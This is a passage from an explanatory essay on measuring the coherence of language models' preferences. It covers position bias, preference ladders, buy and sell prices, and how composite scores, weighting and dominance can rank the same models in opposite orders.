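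Weaker models also tend to have stronger position bias, which produces cycles under this design. Wang and colleagues estimated each model's bias in Elo points, a scale on which 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points on work tasks, so it favoured the first of two otherwise equal tasks by odds of 257 to 1. They then removed every model with a bias of at least 200 points, which means picking the favoured position about 76% of the time when the tasks are otherwise equal.

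| Choices | Models left | Correlation between capability and cycle rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, all models | 20 | −0.67 | below 0.01 |
| Questions, strongly biased models removed | 14 | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| Work tasks, strongly biased models removed | 13 | −0.25 | 0.42 |

The trend on questions mostly remains, although a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). There is little evidence of a trend on work tasks. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.70 to 0.35, which is consistent with either a strong trend or none. Five of the seven excluded models scored below 25 on the index, so removing them also narrowed the range of capability, which tends to weaken any correlation.

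Wang and colleagues consider the result for all 20 models more representative, because they think a model with cycles is incoherent whether the cycles come from position bias or from inconsistent values. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict whether a model's choices will conflict in use, since the options have to be listed in some order. But the result doesn't show that more capable models have more transitive preferences, because the same trend would appear if they only had less position bias. The study also reports a trend in preference strength, a measure that leaves position bias out.

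Reasoning before answering may explain part of both trends. The six most capable models in the study all reasoned first, and the six least capable did not. Models that reasoned had an average position bias of 101 points on work tasks, compared with 417 for the others. Tak and colleagues could better separate reasoning from capability because they tested some models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the models' scores on the axioms, so the same model's test results may depend on how long it is allowed to think.

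### Preferences that don't work as incentives

A consistent ranking of outcomes would matter more if it also guided what a model does, and Mazeika and colleagues give some evidence that it does. They asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with each model's utilities. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. But the models were still only stating what they would choose, so this test is similar to the original one.

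Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: government policies, and lives saved grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

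The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged which piece in each pair was better. They saw each pair in both orders but were not shown the outcomes.

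The judges preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome in 51.2% of 8,400 comparisons, excluding ties and weighting each combination of model, task and area equally. The 95% confidence interval is 48.7% to 53.6%, so the data are consistent with no effect and rule out a large one.

The result could also mean that the models were already doing their best, or that the judges couldn't see differences in quality. Zhou and Ackerman tested these explanations by changing other parts of the prompt across 28 combinations of model and task.

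| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | Combinations with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urging the model to do well or not | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Calling the model "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models could therefore do better, and the judges noticed when they did. Outcomes also mattered in some cases. When the prize would fund something generally harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause, even after the researchers removed refusals.

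Zhou and Ackerman interpret the result as showing that a ranking produced by forced choices has no motivating force. But an agent with real preferences among the outcomes might also behave this way, either because it doesn't believe the sponsor exists or because it thinks a good assistant should work equally hard whoever benefits. The harmful causes fit the second possibility, since developers train models to avoid helping with harm. The experiment does show that a utility function that predicts choices between outcomes may not predict effort well. Preferences over outcomes lead to effort only if the agent also believes that effort makes the preferred outcome more likely and thinks the gain is worth the work.

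### Buying and selling prices

A model's stated prices can conflict even when its choices between options look orderly. Tak and colleagues asked models for the highest price they would pay for small items such as a mug or an umbrella, and the lowest price at which they would sell the same item if someone had just given it to them. People usually ask more to sell an item than they would pay to buy it, which economists call the endowment effect. Every model tested stated, on average, a lower price for selling than for buying.

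Suppose a model with $100 would pay at most $12 for a mug, but would sell a mug for $8 if it had the mug and $100. If one utility function produced both answers, it would have to satisfy two conditions:

1. Having $100 and no mug is exactly as good as having the mug and $88.
2. Having $108 and no mug is exactly as good as having the mug and $100.

The first condition implies that a mug is worth $12 to a model with $100, and the second implies that it is worth only $8 to a model with $108. A single utility function could fit both prices only if an extra $8 cut the mug's value by a third. No ordinary utility function for mugs and money behaves like that, so in practice none fits both prices.

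If the model traded at these prices, someone could sell it the mug for $12 and buy it back for $8, leaving it $4 poorer. A person with the human pattern, who would pay at most $8 for the mug and accept no less than $12, wouldn't lose money this way but would trade less often.

The models may have been estimating market prices rather than stating what the items were worth to them. A mug usually costs more in a shop than its owner can resell it for, so these estimates would also be higher for buying than for selling. To tell which a model was doing, a researcher could give it a budget and let it buy and sell the same mug at prices between its two figures.

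## How can two coherence scores rank the same models in opposite orders?

A model may rank outcomes without a cycle and still name prices for a mug that would lose it money, so it would do well on a transitivity test and badly on an exploitability test. A composite score combines such results into one number. Because designers can reasonably combine them in different ways, two composite scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

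### Ladders of graded outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) questioned the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that larger models have more coherent preferences. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. From the earlier study, they took outcomes with a property that comes in degrees. For each one, they had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse versions and three better ones, giving a "ladder" of seven tiers with the original in the middle. They told it to make changes such as replacing a poor-quality generator with an excellent one, but not changes such as replacing one generator with five.

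A model might look incoherent only because a ladder is badly built, so the researchers audited 146 ladders with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge.

| What the audit checked | Requirement | Ladders kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of tiers | GPT-5.5 picks the better tier in at least 95% of 42 comparisons | 123 |
| Single steps | No strong evidence that the steps change something besides the intended property | 124 |
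| The whole ladder | GPT-5.5 puts all seven tiers in the intended order | 109 |

One hundred ladders passed all three checks. The check on single steps was lenient because the researchers kept 115 ladders with inconclusive results, along with the nine that had six clearly clean steps.

They tested 16 configurations, each a model with reasoning switched on or off. Each configuration compared every tier with 30 fixed statements from other topics, 20 times per pair, with the tier listed first in half of the trials. For one ladder and one comparison statement, the seven win rates form a curve, so each configuration has 3,000 curves. The models also compared the tiers of each ladder directly with one another. Four measures summarise the results:

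- Accuracy is how often a model picks the better of two tiers from the same ladder.
- Strict monotonicity is the share of curves in which the win rate never falls from one tier to the next.
- Isotonic R² measures how closely a curve that only rises, or only falls, can fit the win rates. A perfect fit scores 1.
- The trend score is the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, according to the Jonckheere–Terpstra test.

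| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy (%) | Strict monotonicity (%) | Isotonic R² | Trend score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 98.2 | 80.1 | 0.955 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | off | 98.6 | 79.5 | 0.957 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 98.8 | 76.0 | 0.930 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 99.2 | 74.3 | 0.962 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | on | 94.2 | 74.0 | 0.958 | 74.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | off | 97.7 | 71.9 | 0.965 | 89.6 |
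| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | on | 97.5 | 70.7 | 0.955 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | off | 95.9 | 60.0 | 0.893 | 81.5 |
| Mistral Small | on | 98.9 | 59.8 | 0.949 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | on | 99.4 | 58.6 | 0.914 | 66.3 |
| Ministral 3B | off | 90.8 | 58.2 | 0.916 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 98.5 | 58.2 | 0.928 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 98.4 | 54.1 | 0.932 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 99.0 | 41.3 | 0.880 | 77.2 |
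| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 95.8 | 25.3 | 0.853 | 86.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Base | off | not measured | 10.1 | 0.964 | 87.4 |
| Average | | 97.3 | 59.5 | 0.932 | 77.2 |

The models nearly always picked the better of two tiers, but about four in ten curves had at least one step where the models picked an improved outcome less often. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models are less coherent than earlier work suggested.

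Strict monotonicity follows from strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks A+ over A at least half the time, and A over B 90% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires it to pick A+ over B at least 90% of the time. A rate of 85% violates this condition but not the weak version, which fails only if the rate drops below 50%. The model still prefers both A+ and A to B, so its majority choices contain no cycle. One changed answer in 20 is enough to lower the rate from 90% to 85%.

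Some of the drops may also come from the ladders. Accuracy of 97.3% means about one mistake in the 42 direct comparisons per ladder. If all the mistakes were between neighbouring tiers, which make up 12 of the 42 comparisons, the models would get about 9% of those 12 wrong. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not be able to tell some neighbouring tiers apart. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, which may have helped its own results.

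### Why strict monotonicity and the trend score disagree

Strict monotonicity and the trend score are both meant to show whether better tiers win more often, but their rank correlation across the 16 configurations is about −0.58, so models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Ajayi and colleagues do not report this correlation or combine their measures into a composite. The correlations, composite scores and pair comparisons below are new calculations from their table.

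Three invented curves show how the disagreement can arise.

| Curve | Win rates from tier 1 to tier 7 | Strictly monotone? | Significant upward trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 100% at every tier | yes | no |
| Tied | 50% at every tier | yes | no |
| Rising with one dip | 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 45%, 75%, 90% | no | yes |

The saturated curve could come from a model that prefers every version of a peace treaty to a better generator. This preference is consistent, but it can't get any stronger, so the curve shows no trend.

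One possible cause of the tied curve is a model that always picks the first option. Such a model would get a perfect score on strict monotonicity, but its accuracy would be only 50%. A preferential gap could also produce the curve, since improving one option doesn't break the tie.

Claude Opus 4.6's average curves are notably flat. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves are monotone but only 58.0% have a significant trend, so at least 22% are monotone without a significant trend. By contrast, at least 61% of GPT-5.4 Nano's curves without reasoning have a significant upward trend but also contain a drop.

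The trend score also makes trends look more certain than they are. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so repeated answers to the same prompt are probably near copies, but the test counts them as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

Isotonic R² can't resolve the disagreement between the scores, because a curve that falls steadily scores as well as one that rises. Ajayi and colleagues attribute the base model's high R² and low monotonicity to a strong trend in the wrong direction. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the base model's trend score of 87.4%, which counts only upward trends.

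The choice of measure also affects whether reasoning appears to help. Six models appear in the table both with and without it.

| Measure | Models that improve with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | 5 of 6 |
| Isotonic R² | 4 of 6 |
| Accuracy | 3 of 6 |
| Trend score | 0 of 6 |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent, mainly because strict monotonicity rose by 17 to 33 percentage points in the three GPT-5.4 models, though they note that the trend score fell for all three.

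### Averaging two measures

A developer who wants one score for accuracy and strict monotonicity might average the two with equal weights. GPT-5.4 scores 99.4 on accuracy and 58.6 on strict monotonicity, and Nemotron 3 Super scores 94.2 and 74.0, both with reasoning. Nemotron has the higher average, 84.1 to GPT-5.4's 79.0.

Across the 15 configurations that have both measures, accuracy ranges from 90.8 to 99.4 and monotonicity from 25.3 to 80.1. Because accuracy varies much less, the developer might first put both on the same scale with min-max rescaling, which sets the lowest score on each measure to 0 and the highest to 1.

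| | Rescaled accuracy | Rescaled monotonicity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | (99.4 − 90.8) / 8.6 = 1.00 | (58.6 − 25.3) / 54.8 = 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | (94.2 − 90.8) / 8.6 = 0.40 | (74.0 − 25.3) / 54.8 = 0.89 | 0.64 |

Now GPT-5.4 leads, although neither model's answers have changed and both averages use equal weights.

The ranking reverses because rescaling changes the weight of accuracy relative to monotonicity. One point of accuracy counts as much as one point of monotonicity in the raw average, but as much as about 6.4 points (54.8 / 8.6) after rescaling. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to the scores used to rank countries, warns that min-max rescaling can give more influence to an indicator that varies little.

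We can calculate the weight at which the two models change places. Let w be the weight on accuracy and 1 − w the weight on monotonicity. GPT-5.4 is 5.2 points ahead on accuracy and 15.4 points behind on monotonicity, so the two tie when

5.2w = 15.4(1 − w), which gives w = 15.4 / 20.6 ≈ 0.75.

GPT-5.4 leads on the raw scores if accuracy has more than about 75% of the weight, and on the rescaled scores if it has more than about 32%. Both thresholds mean that GPT-5.4 leads if one raw point of accuracy is worth more than about three raw points of monotonicity.

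Min-max rescaling also makes the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose the developer adds a program that answers every question by coin toss, with accuracy of about 50% and monotonicity close to zero. These low scores would widen the ranges and raise the averages to 0.91 for Nemotron and 0.87 for GPT-5.4, so Nemotron would lead again. The score is therefore not menu-invariant, which is one of the properties that the portfolio study tested in language models.

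The OECD handbook points out that equal weights are still weights, and that all weights are value judgements. Even the strict monotonicity score is a weighted average of topics. Of the 100 ladders, 29 are on US politics, four on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion. The configurations with reasoning averaged 89% on life and species but 43% on religion. Religion has 1% of the weight in the overall score, and would have about 8% if each of the 12 topics counted equally. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that incoherence is concentrated where the training texts disagree about values. They cite religion and personal freedom, which have only four ladders between them.

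Weighting can't solve the problem when the measures are negatively correlated. Sha and Zhao (2026) proved in *BenchScope* that the correlation between two benchmarks limits how strongly any positively weighted average of them can correlate with both. In one group of models, a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark had a correlation of −0.64, so no such average could correlate above 0.42 with both.

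The limit follows from treating two standardised scores as arrows separated by an angle whose cosine is their correlation, r. A weighted average of the scores is an arrow between them. The lower of its two correlations with the scores is highest when it bisects the angle, and both correlations are then √((1 + r)/2). For the ranks on strict monotonicity and the trend score, r is −0.58, so no composite can have a correlation above about 0.46 with both, and it would represent neither of them well.

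### Arithmetic and geometric means

An arithmetic mean lets a strong result make up for a weak one. A geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, allows less of this. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores how efficiently organisations use AI, describes a disagreement between the two means as informative because it shows that an organisation's good average depends on a strong result offsetting a weak one.

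GPT-5.4 without reasoning and Llama 3.1 8B show the difference.

| | Rescaled accuracy | Rescaled monotonicity | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

GPT-5.4 is narrowly ahead on the arithmetic mean and clearly behind on the geometric mean, because its monotonicity is low.

If you multiply every model's result on one test by the same number, all the geometric means change in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses a geometric mean so that changing the number of questions in a benchmark doesn't change that benchmark's influence on the total.

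Min-max rescaling removes this advantage because it also subtracts the lowest score. The weakest model on each measure gets a zero, which makes its geometric mean zero. Of the 15 models, Ministral 3B has the lowest accuracy and GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning has the lowest monotonicity. Both would score zero, although Ministral's monotonicity is more than twice Nano's. *The Token Efficiency Index* replaces zeros with one billionth to keep the calculation possible, but these models would still score near zero.

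The choice of mean often makes little difference to the ranking. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well models handle long texts, combines three scores with a harmonic mean, which penalises weak results more heavily than an arithmetic or geometric mean does. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 has a harmonic mean of 54 (*ATLAS* gives 50.6, apparently by mistake) and an arithmetic mean of 70. Yet replacing the harmonic mean with either alternative moved none of the 26 models by more than three places.

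The method matters more when models have uneven results. Accuracy and strict monotonicity have a rank correlation of only about 0.10 across the 15 configurations, which means that many models do well on one and poorly on the other.

### When the weights don't matter

GLM-4.5 Hybrid does better without reasoning than with it on all four measures. One model dominates another when it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The weights then can't reverse the order. If the differences in its favour are d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄, its lead in a weighted average is

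w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄.

No difference or weight is negative, so neither is the sum. Rescaling doesn't reverse the order either, as long as higher scores stay higher.

If neither of two models dominates the other, each is ahead on at least one measure, and either ranks first when a measure it leads on gets enough weight. Ranking models only by dominance avoids every dispute about weights but leaves many pairs unranked. The 15 configurations with complete results form 105 pairs.

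| Measures | Pairs in which one model dominates |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and strict monotonicity | 56 of 105 |
| All four | 9 of 105 |

Most of the drop comes from adding the trend score, on which a coherent model with saturated preferences does badly. Adding a measure that doesn't track the criterion can therefore make clearly ordered models incomparable, so researchers need to choose the measures before they look for dominance.

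*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a similar approach for tests in which people choose between two models' responses. It excludes a model only if another model has a higher score on every objective. With code, mathematics and instruction-following as the objectives, three models remain.

Small differences may be noise, so *PerfArena* (2026), which compares the speed, energy use and memory use of code written by language models, counts a difference only if it is statistically significant. One model dominates another if it is significantly better on at least one measure and significantly worse on none. *PerfArena* describes a dominated model as inferior under any weighting, but this isn't always true when small differences count as ties. Suppose that a difference of 2 points is significant and a difference of 1 point is not. A model that is 2 points better on speed and 1 point worse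 on both energy and memory use then dominates the other model, but its weighted average is lower if speed gets less than a third of the weight.

| Model | Speed | Energy | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A dominates B because it is significantly better on speed and ties on the rest. Likewise, B dominates C on energy, and C dominates A on memory. All three models have the same average, yet dominance forms a cycle. This happens for the same reason the coffee drinker's preferences were intransitive, which is that several differences too small to count can add up to one that does.

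### How capability trends depend on the measure

Studies of capability reach different conclusions partly because they use different measures.

| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Cycles in choices between questions | More capable models have fewer cycles |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Strict monotonicity | No steady trend with size |
| Hägele and colleagues | Error-incoherence | Lower in larger models on easy questions, with a noisy trend the other way on the hardest |

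These results are compatible. As models improve, their majority choices can become more orderly while small drops in their win rates remain, and error-incoherence measures neither.

The measures can even disagree within one family of models. The table gives the results for the three sizes of GPT-5.4 without reasoning.

| Measure | Nano | Mini | Standard | With increasing size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
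| Accuracy | 95.8% | 98.4% | 99.0% | rises |
| Strict monotonicity | 25.3% | 54.1% | 41.3% | rises, then falls |
| Trend score | 86.1% | 82.3% | 77.2% | falls |

The same three patterns appear when the models reason first, and in both cases accuracy and the trend score rank the three sizes in opposite orders. Coherence therefore rises with scale, as Mazeika and colleagues concluded, if it is measured only by accuracy, but falls if it is measured only by the trend score.

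Ajayi and colleagues emphasise strict monotonicity and conclude that coherence does not simply grow with model size. They also note that Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B do about as well on strict monotonicity as the much more capable GPT-5.4 with reasoning. They suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may explain this, but they haven't tested it. Three sizes from one developer are also too few to establish a general trend.

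The relationship between two measures can also change with the set of models. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between the mathematics and reasoning benchmarks in a selected group of 188 models, but about +0.5 across all 4,576 models in their data. They attribute the reversal to differences in model size. The correlation of −0.58 between strict monotonicity and the trend score comes from only 16 configurations, several of which are the same model tested twice, and might not hold in a larger set.

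### Economic indices that agree

Economists have several indices of how far a shopper's purchases depart from rational choice, and these tend to agree. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) uses the Afriat efficiency index to study Danish households, partly because earlier work found that the alternatives correlate closely with it. Such agreement could suggest that the choice of coherence measure matters little.

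However, the indices measure violations of a single criterion, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) defines four of them. One is the money pump index from the earlier examples, and the others work as follows:

- The Afriat efficiency index starts from the amount a shopper spent on each basket. It is the largest fraction of that amount at which the violations disappear, if only baskets cheaper than the reduced amount count as rejected.
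- The Houtman–Maks index is the largest number of purchases that are consistent with one another.
- The minimum cost index is the cheapest way to break every cycle by dropping some of the revealed preferences, as a share of spending.

Close agreement between these indices is not evidence that transitivity, invariance and stability occur together, because the indices measure much the same property.

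Even two measures of the same criterion can disagree. Andrews notes that the Afriat index can be perfect although a shopper's choices violate GARP, if the shopper spends exactly what the rejected basket would have cost.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 | 2 apples | $2 | $2 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 pears | $4 | $2 |

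In the first week Carol buys the apples when she could have afforded the pears, so she reveals that she likes the apples at least as much. In the second week she buys the pears although the apples are cheaper, which reveals a strict preference for the pears. Together, these choices violate GARP. But if we reduce her first week's spending even slightly, the pears no longer count as affordable and the violation disappears.

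Bob, who bought each basket when the other was cheaper, has smaller violations by one index and larger ones by two others.

| Index | Bob | Carol | Who looks more rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat efficiency | 80% | 100% | Carol |
| Money pump | 20% | 33% | Bob |
| Houtman–Maks | 1 of 2 purchases | 1 of 2 purchases | neither |
| Minimum cost | 10% | 0% | Carol |

Purchases with exactly equal costs are rare in real shopping data, which may be one reason the indices agree there.

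The same index can also give very different results for different data. Crawford and Pless found an average Afriat efficiency of 0.51 for Danish shoppers, while two earlier studies of shopping data found 0.97 and 0.99. The earlier studies grouped purchases by month and had about 25 observations per household. Crawford and Pless used daily purchases of individual products and had about 129. An extra observation can add violations but never remove them, so the index tends to fall as the data grow. Crawford and Pless also had to estimate most prices, because households buy only a few products on any day, and this may have added violations. So an average of 0.51 doesn't show that the Danish shoppers are half as rational as those in the earlier studies.

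### Reporting results without hiding the choices

The simplest remedy is to report each criterion separately. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* does this with six indices, including one for continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in preference. If we average the four scores given earlier for completeness, reflexivity, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, Claude 4.5 Haiku gets 0.60 and GPT-4o gets 0.58. The average hides that GPT-4o's transitivity is perfect and Haiku's is the lowest of the 12 models.

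Sha and Zhao found that the six benchmarks on a leaderboard overlapped so much that they were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Two of them had a correlation of 0.96, so averaging all six counted nearly the same ability twice. With randomly chosen weights, the leading model changed 38% of the time. A coherence score could have the same problem if it included several measures of position bias and only one of transitivity.

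Developers sometimes need a single score, for example to choose which model to deploy. The OECD handbook recommends varying each choice behind the score, including the measures, rescaling, weights and type of mean, and publishing the resulting range of ranks. Two recent benchmarks show how this distinguishes robust results from those that depend on arbitrary scoring choices.

*Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026), which tests how well models add log messages to programs, tried 512 combinations of weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in every programming language under every combination, but the order of closely matched mid-ranked models depended on the weights. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which tests whether models adjust how they express certainty, found that the same four models led under every rule it tried, but that the order of the top three was an artefact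 of the weights.

For GPT-5.4 and Nemotron 3 Super, the equivalent report would give both pairs of scores and state that GPT-5.4 leads only if a point of accuracy is worth more than about three points of monotonicity. Readers could then decide which matters more for their intended use. Accuracy may matter most if the model will compare versions of one product, but there is more reason to care about monotonicity if it will weigh improved offers against unrelated alternatives.
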